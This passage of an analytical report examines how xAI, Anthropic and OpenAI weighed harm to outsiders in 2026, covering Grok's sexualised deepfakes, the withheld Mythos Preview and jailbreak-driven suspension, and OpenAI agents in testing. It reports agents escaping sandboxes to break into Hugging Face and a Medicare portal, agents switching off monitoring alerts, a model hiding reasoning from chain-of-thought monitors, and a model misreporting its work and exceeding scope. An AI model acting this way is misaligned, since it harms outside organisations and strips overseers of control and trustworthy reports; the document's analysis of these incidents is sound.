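More damaging claims are still allegations. Vergnolle cites a lawsuit that accuses xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material, and a complaint that says the company did not install "industry-standard guardrails". If the complaint is right, rivals had already shown that safeguards were practical, and xAI would find it harder to argue that they were too costly or not yet possible. She also links to a Le Monde report from March 2026 that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. Proof of that would be strong evidence that he gave very little weight to other people's harm,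 because he would have used it as publicity. The Commission has ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*, so better evidence may exist.

### The argument that users are responsible

X's main public defence was that users are responsible for what they ask Grok to make. This has some merit, since the user picks the victim and types the request, and most people do not blame the maker of a photo editor for every picture made with it. Many countries also punish people who create or share such images.

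Unlike an ordinary photo editor, Grok carried out one-line requests to undress strangers and then published the results. xAI ran Grok on its own servers and could refuse any request. Punishing users is also slow, while Grok was producing about 190 sexualised images a minute by CCDH's estimate. The user and the company can both be at fault.

The defence also does little to show how much weight xAI gave to the people depicted. The weight w applies to all the harm a developer expects, whoever is to blame for it, so a company that gave outsiders equal weight would count foreseeable misuse in full. If xAI left this harm out because users would commit it, it was discounting the harm, even if it had a reason. xAI may instead have believed that the threat of punishment would deter nearly everyone. In that case it expected little harm, and by the first days of January it could see that it had been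 wrong.

### What the order of the fixes shows

xAI's decision to leave the editor running in early January is therefore more informative than its decision to launch it. It resembles Cruise's decision to keep driving after it knew about the dragging, but the dragging was a single rare event, whereas Grok was making about 270,000 sexualised images a day at CCDH's average rate. If that rate was steady, Grok made about a million of them in the four days between Ofcom's letter and the restriction to subscribers. xAI could have switched off all editing of people while it worked on a filter, though this would have meant some lost use.

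xAI's first step was instead to limit the feature on X to paying users. This reduced the number of people who could make the images and made the rest easier to trace through their payment details. But paying customers could still make them, and the restriction may have sold some subscriptions. Adding a paywall before a filter doesn't necessarily reflect the company's priorities, because a filter that recognises real people in revealing clothing takes longer to build. But xAI had the filter on X five days after the paywall, three weeks after the first complaints. If it had started after the incident in May, it could probably have had one before the button appeared.

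Reuters found that, despite the filter, Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports. Particle.news reports that 29% of the sexualised images of minors CCDH had found remained up after the January blocks. Either xAI found the problem harder than it had expected, or it stopped working on it once the worst of the publicity had passed.

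The fixes are weak evidence that the company was concerned for the people depicted. It introduced the paywall on the day of Ofcom's deadline and the filter two days after the formal investigation opened. A company that cared only about fines would have acted at about the same time, but so might one that responded to the public outcry out of real concern.

The delay, the laughing emojis and the lack of an opt-out suggest that xAI gave little weight to harm to people who never used Grok. An opt-out would have been easy to build and would have given people some say over the pictures they posted, though it would not have protected people whose pictures others had posted. The best alternative explanation is that Musk and his staff saw the images as harmless jokes, and so thought the harm was minor rather than giving it little weight. Musk's reposting of an image of himself in a bikini fits this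 explanation, but the explanation is a poor one for the images of children, which governments were already complaining about.

### Regulators and the EU ban

British law already required X to update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service. Ofcom is investigating, among other things, whether X did so, according to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. After X introduced the January filter, Ofcom called it a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, and the British data protection regulator opened its own, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

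Nine months later, Ofcom had not reached a finding. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, narrows the case to illegal content. Ofcom had discovered that accounts without age verification could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X corrected this immediately. That fault concerned what children see as users of the site and was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom has less power over the separate Grok app because British law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots. In the EU, the Commission's DSA investigation was still open in early December 2026.

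The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to ban two kinds of system from 2 December 2026. The first generates or alters realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second generates or alters child sexual abuse material.

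A provider breaks the ban if such material is the system's purpose, or if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The provider must account for foreseeable misuse, so it can't defend itself by arguing that users are responsible. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce it. Deployers, defined in the AI Act as those who use a system for non-private purposes, break the ban only if they set out to make such material.

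The ban does not cover everything that caused the outcry. Its recitals exclude realistic, partly nude pictures of adults that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so many of the bikini images in CCDH's 3 million would remain lawful under it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions pictures of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in explaining why the EU acted, and those pictures may also remain lawful.

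Violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, and individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court. UA.News, relaying Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed national regulators to enforce it.

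## Claude Mythos Preview: a release held back to let others fix their software

xAI gave its image editor to everyone on X and added a filter afterwards. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, took a more cautious course in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be unusually good at finding flaws in software. It announced the model on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. Instead it gave access to a limited group of companies and organisations so that they could repair their software first.

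Most of the people at risk were outsiders, because nearly everyone relies on the same few operating systems and web browsers.

### The evidence of danger

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the early-access programme, reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The makers of the affected software have fixed the examples Anthropic described, so others can check them. The total is harder to check because Anthropic is keeping many details secret until fixes exist. It has published cryptographic hashes of these details, digital fingerprints that will let it prove later what it knew in April.

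The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network, built by the institute, that takes 32 steps to take over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever succeeded. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

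Because the model made only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The more important limitation is that no one was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, based on industrial equipment. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version had completed all of AISI's simulations by May.

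The danger AISI could confirm therefore falls mainly on organisations with poor security. Many of these are probably small and have no security staff.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives these hacking skills as the main reason for withholding the model. According to a footnote, the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this decision, so the policy did not oblige Anthropic to withhold a similar model later.

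Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview since 24 February. Before allowing wide internal use, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's internal systems. The aim was narrow, given that Anthropic's models later got into outside organisations' systems during tests.

### Who got access first

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose them itself, although it was discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

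Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but did not block suspicious ones, since a defender looking for a flaw may ask for the same thing as an attacker. It offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and any fixes it could disclose.

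Anthropic's announcement mentions attacks on hospitals and schools, which it says can put lives at risk, but no hospitals or schools were among the launch partners. This makes sense because a hospital can't repair the code of an operating system it doesn't own, while one repair by the maker protects every customer who installs the update.

But the hospital is protected only once it installs the update, and some medical equipment runs on software that its maker no longer supports. Small software firms, by contrast, could have used the model to repair their own products. A company that sells record-keeping software to a few hundred schools probably doesn't count as critical infrastructure, but a flaw in its product could expose many children's records.

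### The June releases

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a successor in two versions: Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for partners in the early-access programme. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company had moved from judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient to offering a public version. Both versions use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When they flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

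The public thus got most of the new model's abilities without its hacking skills, as long as nobody found a way round the classifiers. Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for one, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic released the model anyway, reasoning that any remaining jailbreak would be slow and costly enough for the company to detect and stop before anyone used it widely.

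That decision left outsiders with some risk. However, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, which annoyed paying customers, and it doubled its safeguards staff in the month before launch. Its willingness to do both is modest evidence that it took the danger seriously.

In its *System Card* (2026) for the June models, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons, meaning that it can make them more capable. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its threshold for help in creating novel weapons, but it was less sure of this than with earlier models. In a separate passage on hacking, it reported that Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at tasks such as turning flaws into working attacks, but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. It described Fable 5's hacking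 safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

### Eighteen days of suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality straight away, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

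Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the launch partners. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

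If so, the bypass added very little risk. The government's reasoning is harder to assess. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The suspension can be defended even if this bypass was harmless. When researchers get round a safeguard so soon after launch, a worse bypass is more likely to exist. Customers lose a few weeks' use of a product during a suspension, but an attacker with a serious bypass could do lasting damage to people who never used the product. However, testers had already spent thousands of hours looking for a serious bypass, and Anthropic had warned at launch that minor ones would turn up.

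Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. These criteria mostly measure what the attacker gains, and none covers how many people are exposed or how well they can protect themselves.

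The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from the people repairing software. Some US organisations got it back after the government approved them on 26 June, but Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting four days later. The suspension did not affect Anthropic's other models, so some of these partners may still have had Mythos Preview. Even so, outsiders who depend on software made abroad had reason to worry about the delay.

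### How much time a delay can buy

Withholding a model protects outsiders only until attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere, and it does lasting good only if people repair software in the meantime. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a rough idea of how long they might have. In July 2026 the institute published tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated network attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

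For Mythos Preview, that would give defenders from 7 April until some time between early August and early November 2026. After that, attackers might be able to download a similar model. Some partners had slightly longer because they had begun work several weeks before the announcement.

Whether a few months is enough depends on how fast software makers write fixes and how fast everyone else installs them. Suppose makers fix 20% of the remaining serious flaws each month. The table compares an organisation that installs every fix immediately with one that installs each fix three months after its release.

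| When attackers get a similar model | Flaws still open, fixes installed immediately | Flaws still open, three months behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 4 months | 41% | 80% |
| After 7 months | 21% | 41% |

With a four-month lag, the slower organisation has closed a fifth of its holes, while the faster one has closed three-fifths. The numbers are invented, but the pattern would hold at other rates of repair. A delay helps people who update promptly much more than people who don't. The organisations that seem most exposed in AISI's simulation are probably among the slowest to update.

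AISI's estimate is also an uncertain guide to Mythos Preview in particular. The Chinese models had caught up with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but AISI warns that this does not predict when open models will match the larger jump that followed. AISI tested only two models, on networks without defenders, and did not try hard to get the best out of them, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. On the other hand, The Decoder reports that a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading US models in joint British and American tests. Some of those US models may be better than Mythos Preview, so the result doesn't show how far Kimi K3 was behind it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

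The estimate also leaves out rival models that run only on their developers' servers. AISI counts OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month as Mythos Preview, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Holding back Mythos Preview could not protect anyone from misuse of GPT-5.5, because that protection depended on OpenAI's safeguards.

Experts also disagree about whether there was a jump. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models are in line with long-term trends, and cites a largely accurate forecast of scores on a software engineering test. AISI's tests are more relevant because they measure hacking directly. AISI had already raised its estimate of the pace of progress, and Mythos Preview exceeded the new estimate. If the Forum is right, rivals were probably close behind, and the delay gave others less time to fix their software.

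Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and took this as a reason to start repairs quickly, though a developer can also use the same belief to justify a release. Anthropic's choice makes sense even if one counts only marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds, because that includes any harm attackers do with the model before they could have got a similar one elsewhere.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was also meant to protect outsiders, because the company feared that people would misuse the text the model could generate. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, defends both decisions but says they differ in an important way, since OpenAI acted out of general caution about a model that proved harmless, while Anthropic had identified a specific danger. Outsiders also had much less to do while they waited for GPT-2, since they could look for signs of misuse or study how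 to detect generated text but had no list of flaws to repair.

### Criticisms of the decision

Some critics suspect a commercial motive. The launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services also offered participants access to the model. Early access gave large firms an advantage over smaller competitors and gave Anthropic prominent customers at more than twice the price it later charged for Mythos 5. A limited release also suits a company that is short of computing power. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, writes that Anthropic later planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions because of concerns about capacity, until competition from OpenAI forced it to reconsider. If Anthropic couldn't have served many more customers in April, it gave up less revenue by waiting than it appears.

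Even if a general release would have brought in more money, holding the model back doesn't show that Anthropic put a high weight on harm to others. Anthropic estimated the worldwide cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year. Suppose it expected a general release without safeguards to raise that by 1% over the nine weeks, or about $860 million, and that waiting cost it $200 million in profit. Holding back would then make sense for any developer with a weight w above 0.23. If it expected a 5% rise, a weight of 0.05 would be enough. The more harm Anthropic expected, the less we can infer from its decision about how much it cared, and fear of lawsuits or government action may also have influenced the decision.

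Others see the decision as publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive. Quinn, reporting for the news site DIGIT, called Mythos "much-hyped" and stressed that AISI could not determine whether it threatened well-defended systems. That is a fair objection to the strongest claims about the model. But AISI did find a large improvement, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute had been running the same tests since 2023 and could compare models on equal terms. Anthropic may well have enjoyed the attention, but the flaws that software makers have since fixed are further evidence that the danger was real.

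For outsiders, the most important objection is that a private company decided whom to protect first. Anthropic gave the people attackers would target no formal role in that choice. It suggested that an independent body might take over this kind of work "in the medium term". Anthropic could reasonably answer that setting one up in April would have taken much of the time available for repairs, and that the makers of the most widely used software were an obvious place to start. But it could still have published its selection criteria and reserved some places for small software firms that serve hospitals or schools.

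Government involvement doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When the US government began approving access in June, American organisations came first. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a three-level access programme that security professionals can apply to. A small software firm with a security specialist can now ask for access, but a school without one still has to wait for its suppliers to fix their software.

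## OpenAI's agents in 2026: outsiders harmed in testing, and two release decisions

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of what attackers might do with it after a general release. In the summer of 2026, outsiders were harmed while OpenAI was still testing its agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. A test has no customers, so any harm almost always falls on the company running it or on outsiders.

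### Whose systems the agents entered

Between 9 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions. The investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to their test. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with such tests. The damage was probably mostly the cost of investigating and repairing the breach, plus whatever trust Hugging Face lost.

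Three weeks earlier, on 18 June, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and ran it without the safeguards that public models usually have. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent reached four Australian government systems.

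California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over these and other incidents. His complaint also cites incidents involving the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. At the time of that report, no court had ruled on the allegations.

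Other developers have had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's head of safeguards told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company later searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins at Australian government sites and found none. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says "every major AI lab" has identified the problem, which would include Google and Meta, but he gave no examples from either in his statement.

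People disagree about whether any harm of this kind is acceptable. The blogger thezvi argues, much as Pigou did about smoke, that some expected damage from training and testing is tolerable if it is well within OpenAI's means and OpenAI pays for it. Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom thezvi quotes, thinks developers must guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems, and must deal with any difficulty this adds to training. Payment would cover the victims' costs without giving them a choice. The Australian government, for example, might have refused any price for letting an unknown agent read files on its server.

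The fines California seeks would in any case be too small to do what Pigou wanted. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named, the total would be $400,000. A court could count differently, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could far exceed the fines.

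### What OpenAI told Australia, and when

OpenAI took 84 days to inform the Australian government of the Medicare breach. Information Age reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI was therefore unaware of the breach for up to 55 days, then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling the government.

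The first delay was a failure of monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. OpenAI may have left this gap because it gave little weight to harm to outsiders, or because it misjudged which runs were dangerous.

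OpenAI chose the second delay and has explained it in two ways. According to Bot Mutiny, the company's own account says it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed report. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He apologised and accepted that OpenAI should have warned the government even with only partial information.

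Both explanations are plausible, but under either one OpenAI gave little thought to the people running the portal. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the flaw existed, so anyone else who found it during those four weeks could probably have used it too. The main drawback for OpenAI of sending a short warning in August would have been publicity. During the same weeks, it published one post about slowing down its training and another about preparing Astra for release. Both posts discuss the Hugging Face breach without mentioning Australia. OpenAI released Astra a week before it sent the email.

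On the other hand, OpenAI found the breach itself and reported it to an agency that apparently did not know about it, which suggests the company was not determined to hide it. Cruise, by contrast, did not mention the dragging in reports to a regulator that had asked for details of the crash. The Australian government was also slow. Services Australia did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

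After Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September, OpenAI became much quicker to report breaches. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* adds that the company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and supports mandatory reporting of breaches.

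California's complaint goes further than the Medicare case by alleging that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with material that was already public. OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem. The number of unpublished incidents proves little by itself, because OpenAI had no outsiders to warn if the other 50 or so never left its own systems.

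### The training pauses

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks it also paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It said that securing its research systems brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

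On 20 September, a model in training got past the new network restrictions and queried a chatbot outside the company. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

California describes the same incident less favourably in its complaint, saying that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. In August, OpenAI had written that when its monitoring flagged a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If California is right and the alarm was of this kind, OpenAI missed its own deadline by about an hour and a half.

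When OpenAI stopped testing in July, it seems to have gone beyond what its published rules required. Under the 2025 text of the Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and only a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Astra, which OpenAI later classified as its first Critical model, was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. The damage was also far below what the framework defines as severe harm.

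OpenAI may have acted to protect itself rather than outsiders. The complaint alleges that agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company, which would give it a reason to want better containment even if it cared only about itself.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had two kinds of evidence about Astra when it released the model on 3 September. The first concerned what Astra could do. Experts tested it on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. The second kind concerned how well the safeguards worked, and most of it compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

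- On a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for Sol.
- In a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.
- Across more than 54,000 simulated office coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour.

The refusal rate is a large improvement but would not be enough on its own. If an attacker made ten attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent, which real ones are not. OpenAI has other defences, including separate classifiers and closer monitoring of high-risk accounts, and these have to stop most of the persistent attackers.

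However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI judged that Astra's better behaviour outweighed this, but that behaviour is harder to verify if the model can hide its reasoning.

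OpenAI said it had to guard against criminals using Astra to attack important systems and against Astra attacking something without permission. Most of the victims in both cases would be outsiders, so OpenAI's stated reason for the safeguards had more to do with them than with users. Under the company's rules, executives make the final decision, but neither the announcement before the release nor the safety overview names anyone who approved the release.

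OpenAI first gave Astra to selected organisations and planned to extend access to paying customers and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses repairing their own systems. A hospital whose records vendor might have used Astra to close a security hole therefore gained some protection from attackers but may have had to wait longer for the repair. By 5 November, OpenAI had announced a separate product for security work, GPT-6 Cyber.

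In terms of the decision rule, OpenAI justified the release with a low estimate of the remaining harm, concluding that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and stressed the benefit to defenders. It did not argue that a rival would soon release something just as dangerous. If OpenAI believed both of its claims, the release alone doesn't show that it discounted harm to outsiders.

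### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal (quoted by thezvi) that the model was worse than Astra in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

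OpenAI's researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. The press reports leave out who made the final decision. They also include no figures from the tests, so it is hard to tell how much worse the model was. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "laziness", meaning a tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Persistence makes an agent useful, but it can also lead the agent into systems it should not enter.

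Associated Press (2026) calls the decision a delay, while The Wall Street Journal says OpenAI scrapped the release. The difference is partly wording, because OpenAI hopes to train later GPT-6 models from the same base.

OpenAI explained the decision mainly in terms of users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed it to the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Misreporting finished work harms whoever relies on the report. A model that exceeds its scope also endangers outsiders. An agent that uses other people's services without permission is behaving much like the agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, though possibly in a milder form.

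This weakens the cancellation as evidence of concern for outsiders. A developer that ignored outsiders might also have withheld a model that misleads customers about its work, because such a model is a bad product. The limits on Astra are better evidence, although OpenAI did release that model. Security firms would pay for Astra's hacking skills, so restricting those skills gives up revenue, largely to protect people who pay OpenAI nothing. A wish to satisfy customers can't explain that choice, although fear of lawsuits could.

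### The review process since November

On 18 November, OpenAI described its current safeguards for each stage from research to external deployment. They have changed most since the summer in research, where the breaches occurred. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that training environments have no live internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

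The automatic stop probably matters more to outsiders than the 35 seconds. If the complaint is right about 20 September, the two hours passed before anyone intervened, and a faster switch would not have shortened them.

In internal deployment, employees can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's chat system, code and infrastructure. IT之家 reports that because this access makes the model harder to isolate, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on real-time monitoring. This stage may be the weakest of the three. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

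For external deployment, OpenAI's post covers large-scale misuse and misbehaviour. It also has a section on responding to incidents and disclosing them.

OpenAI also wants to review models before they reach any of these checkpoints. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes that developers be required to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, as in aviation, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. In its guidelines, OpenAI lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers, and asks for dissenting views. By November, it was saying that the new process slows releases but gives it more confidence in them.

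All three approvers work for OpenAI. thezvi wants the board and technical staff to have a veto too, which would spread power more widely within the company but still leave out people such as the staff of Services Australia. He also wants OpenAI to treat an attempted breach as an incident even if something stops it. That would help outsiders, because a failed attempt gives OpenAI a warning before anyone gets hurt.

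It is too early to tell how well the process works. OpenAI has continued to release models, and GPT-6.2 Sol was on sale by 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). The embedded evaluators who began work in November still have reports to come, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Harm or exposure

OpenAI became more cautious between July and November. It may have been responding to evidence that its systems could hurt people, or to bad publicity and the cost of further incidents. One way to tell these motives apart is to compare when OpenAI learned of each problem with when the public did.

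| Problem | When OpenAI knew | When the public knew | OpenAI's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face breach | By 21 July | From 16 July, through Hugging Face | Two-week training pause; largest run held until 28 August |
| Astra possibly at the Critical level | 7 August | In August, through OpenAI | More monitoring, a delayed release and limits on hacking functions |
| Medicare breach | By 12 August | Late September, through Albanese | Email after at least 29 days; apology in October |
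| Query to an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within about a week, through OpenAI | 11-day halt |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's test results | By 28 September | 28 September, through the press and OpenAI | Release withheld |

The second, fourth and fifth rows favour the view that OpenAI responded to signs of danger. It acted on test results or on an incident that hurt nobody, and seems to have done so before outsiders could have pressed it about those particular problems. Stopping its most important training for 11 days over one chatbot query is a strong response. OpenAI later said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. That is OpenAI's own assessment, but thezvi also thought that withholding GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic in a strong position.

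The Medicare case supports the other view. It is the only case in the table in which OpenAI knew for weeks about harm to a particular outsider while the public did not, and OpenAI was slow to respond to that outsider. The harm was fairly small, so this is limited evidence.

The other rows are hard to interpret because OpenAI was under close public scrutiny after July. Another breach would have brought more headlines, more lawsuits and perhaps new laws, so even a purely selfish company had good reason to act early on small warnings. The 11-day halt came around the time Albanese revealed the Medicare breach. ITPro likewise interprets the deal with outside evaluators as a response to political pressure, since OpenAI had promised independent assessments in an accord with the White House.

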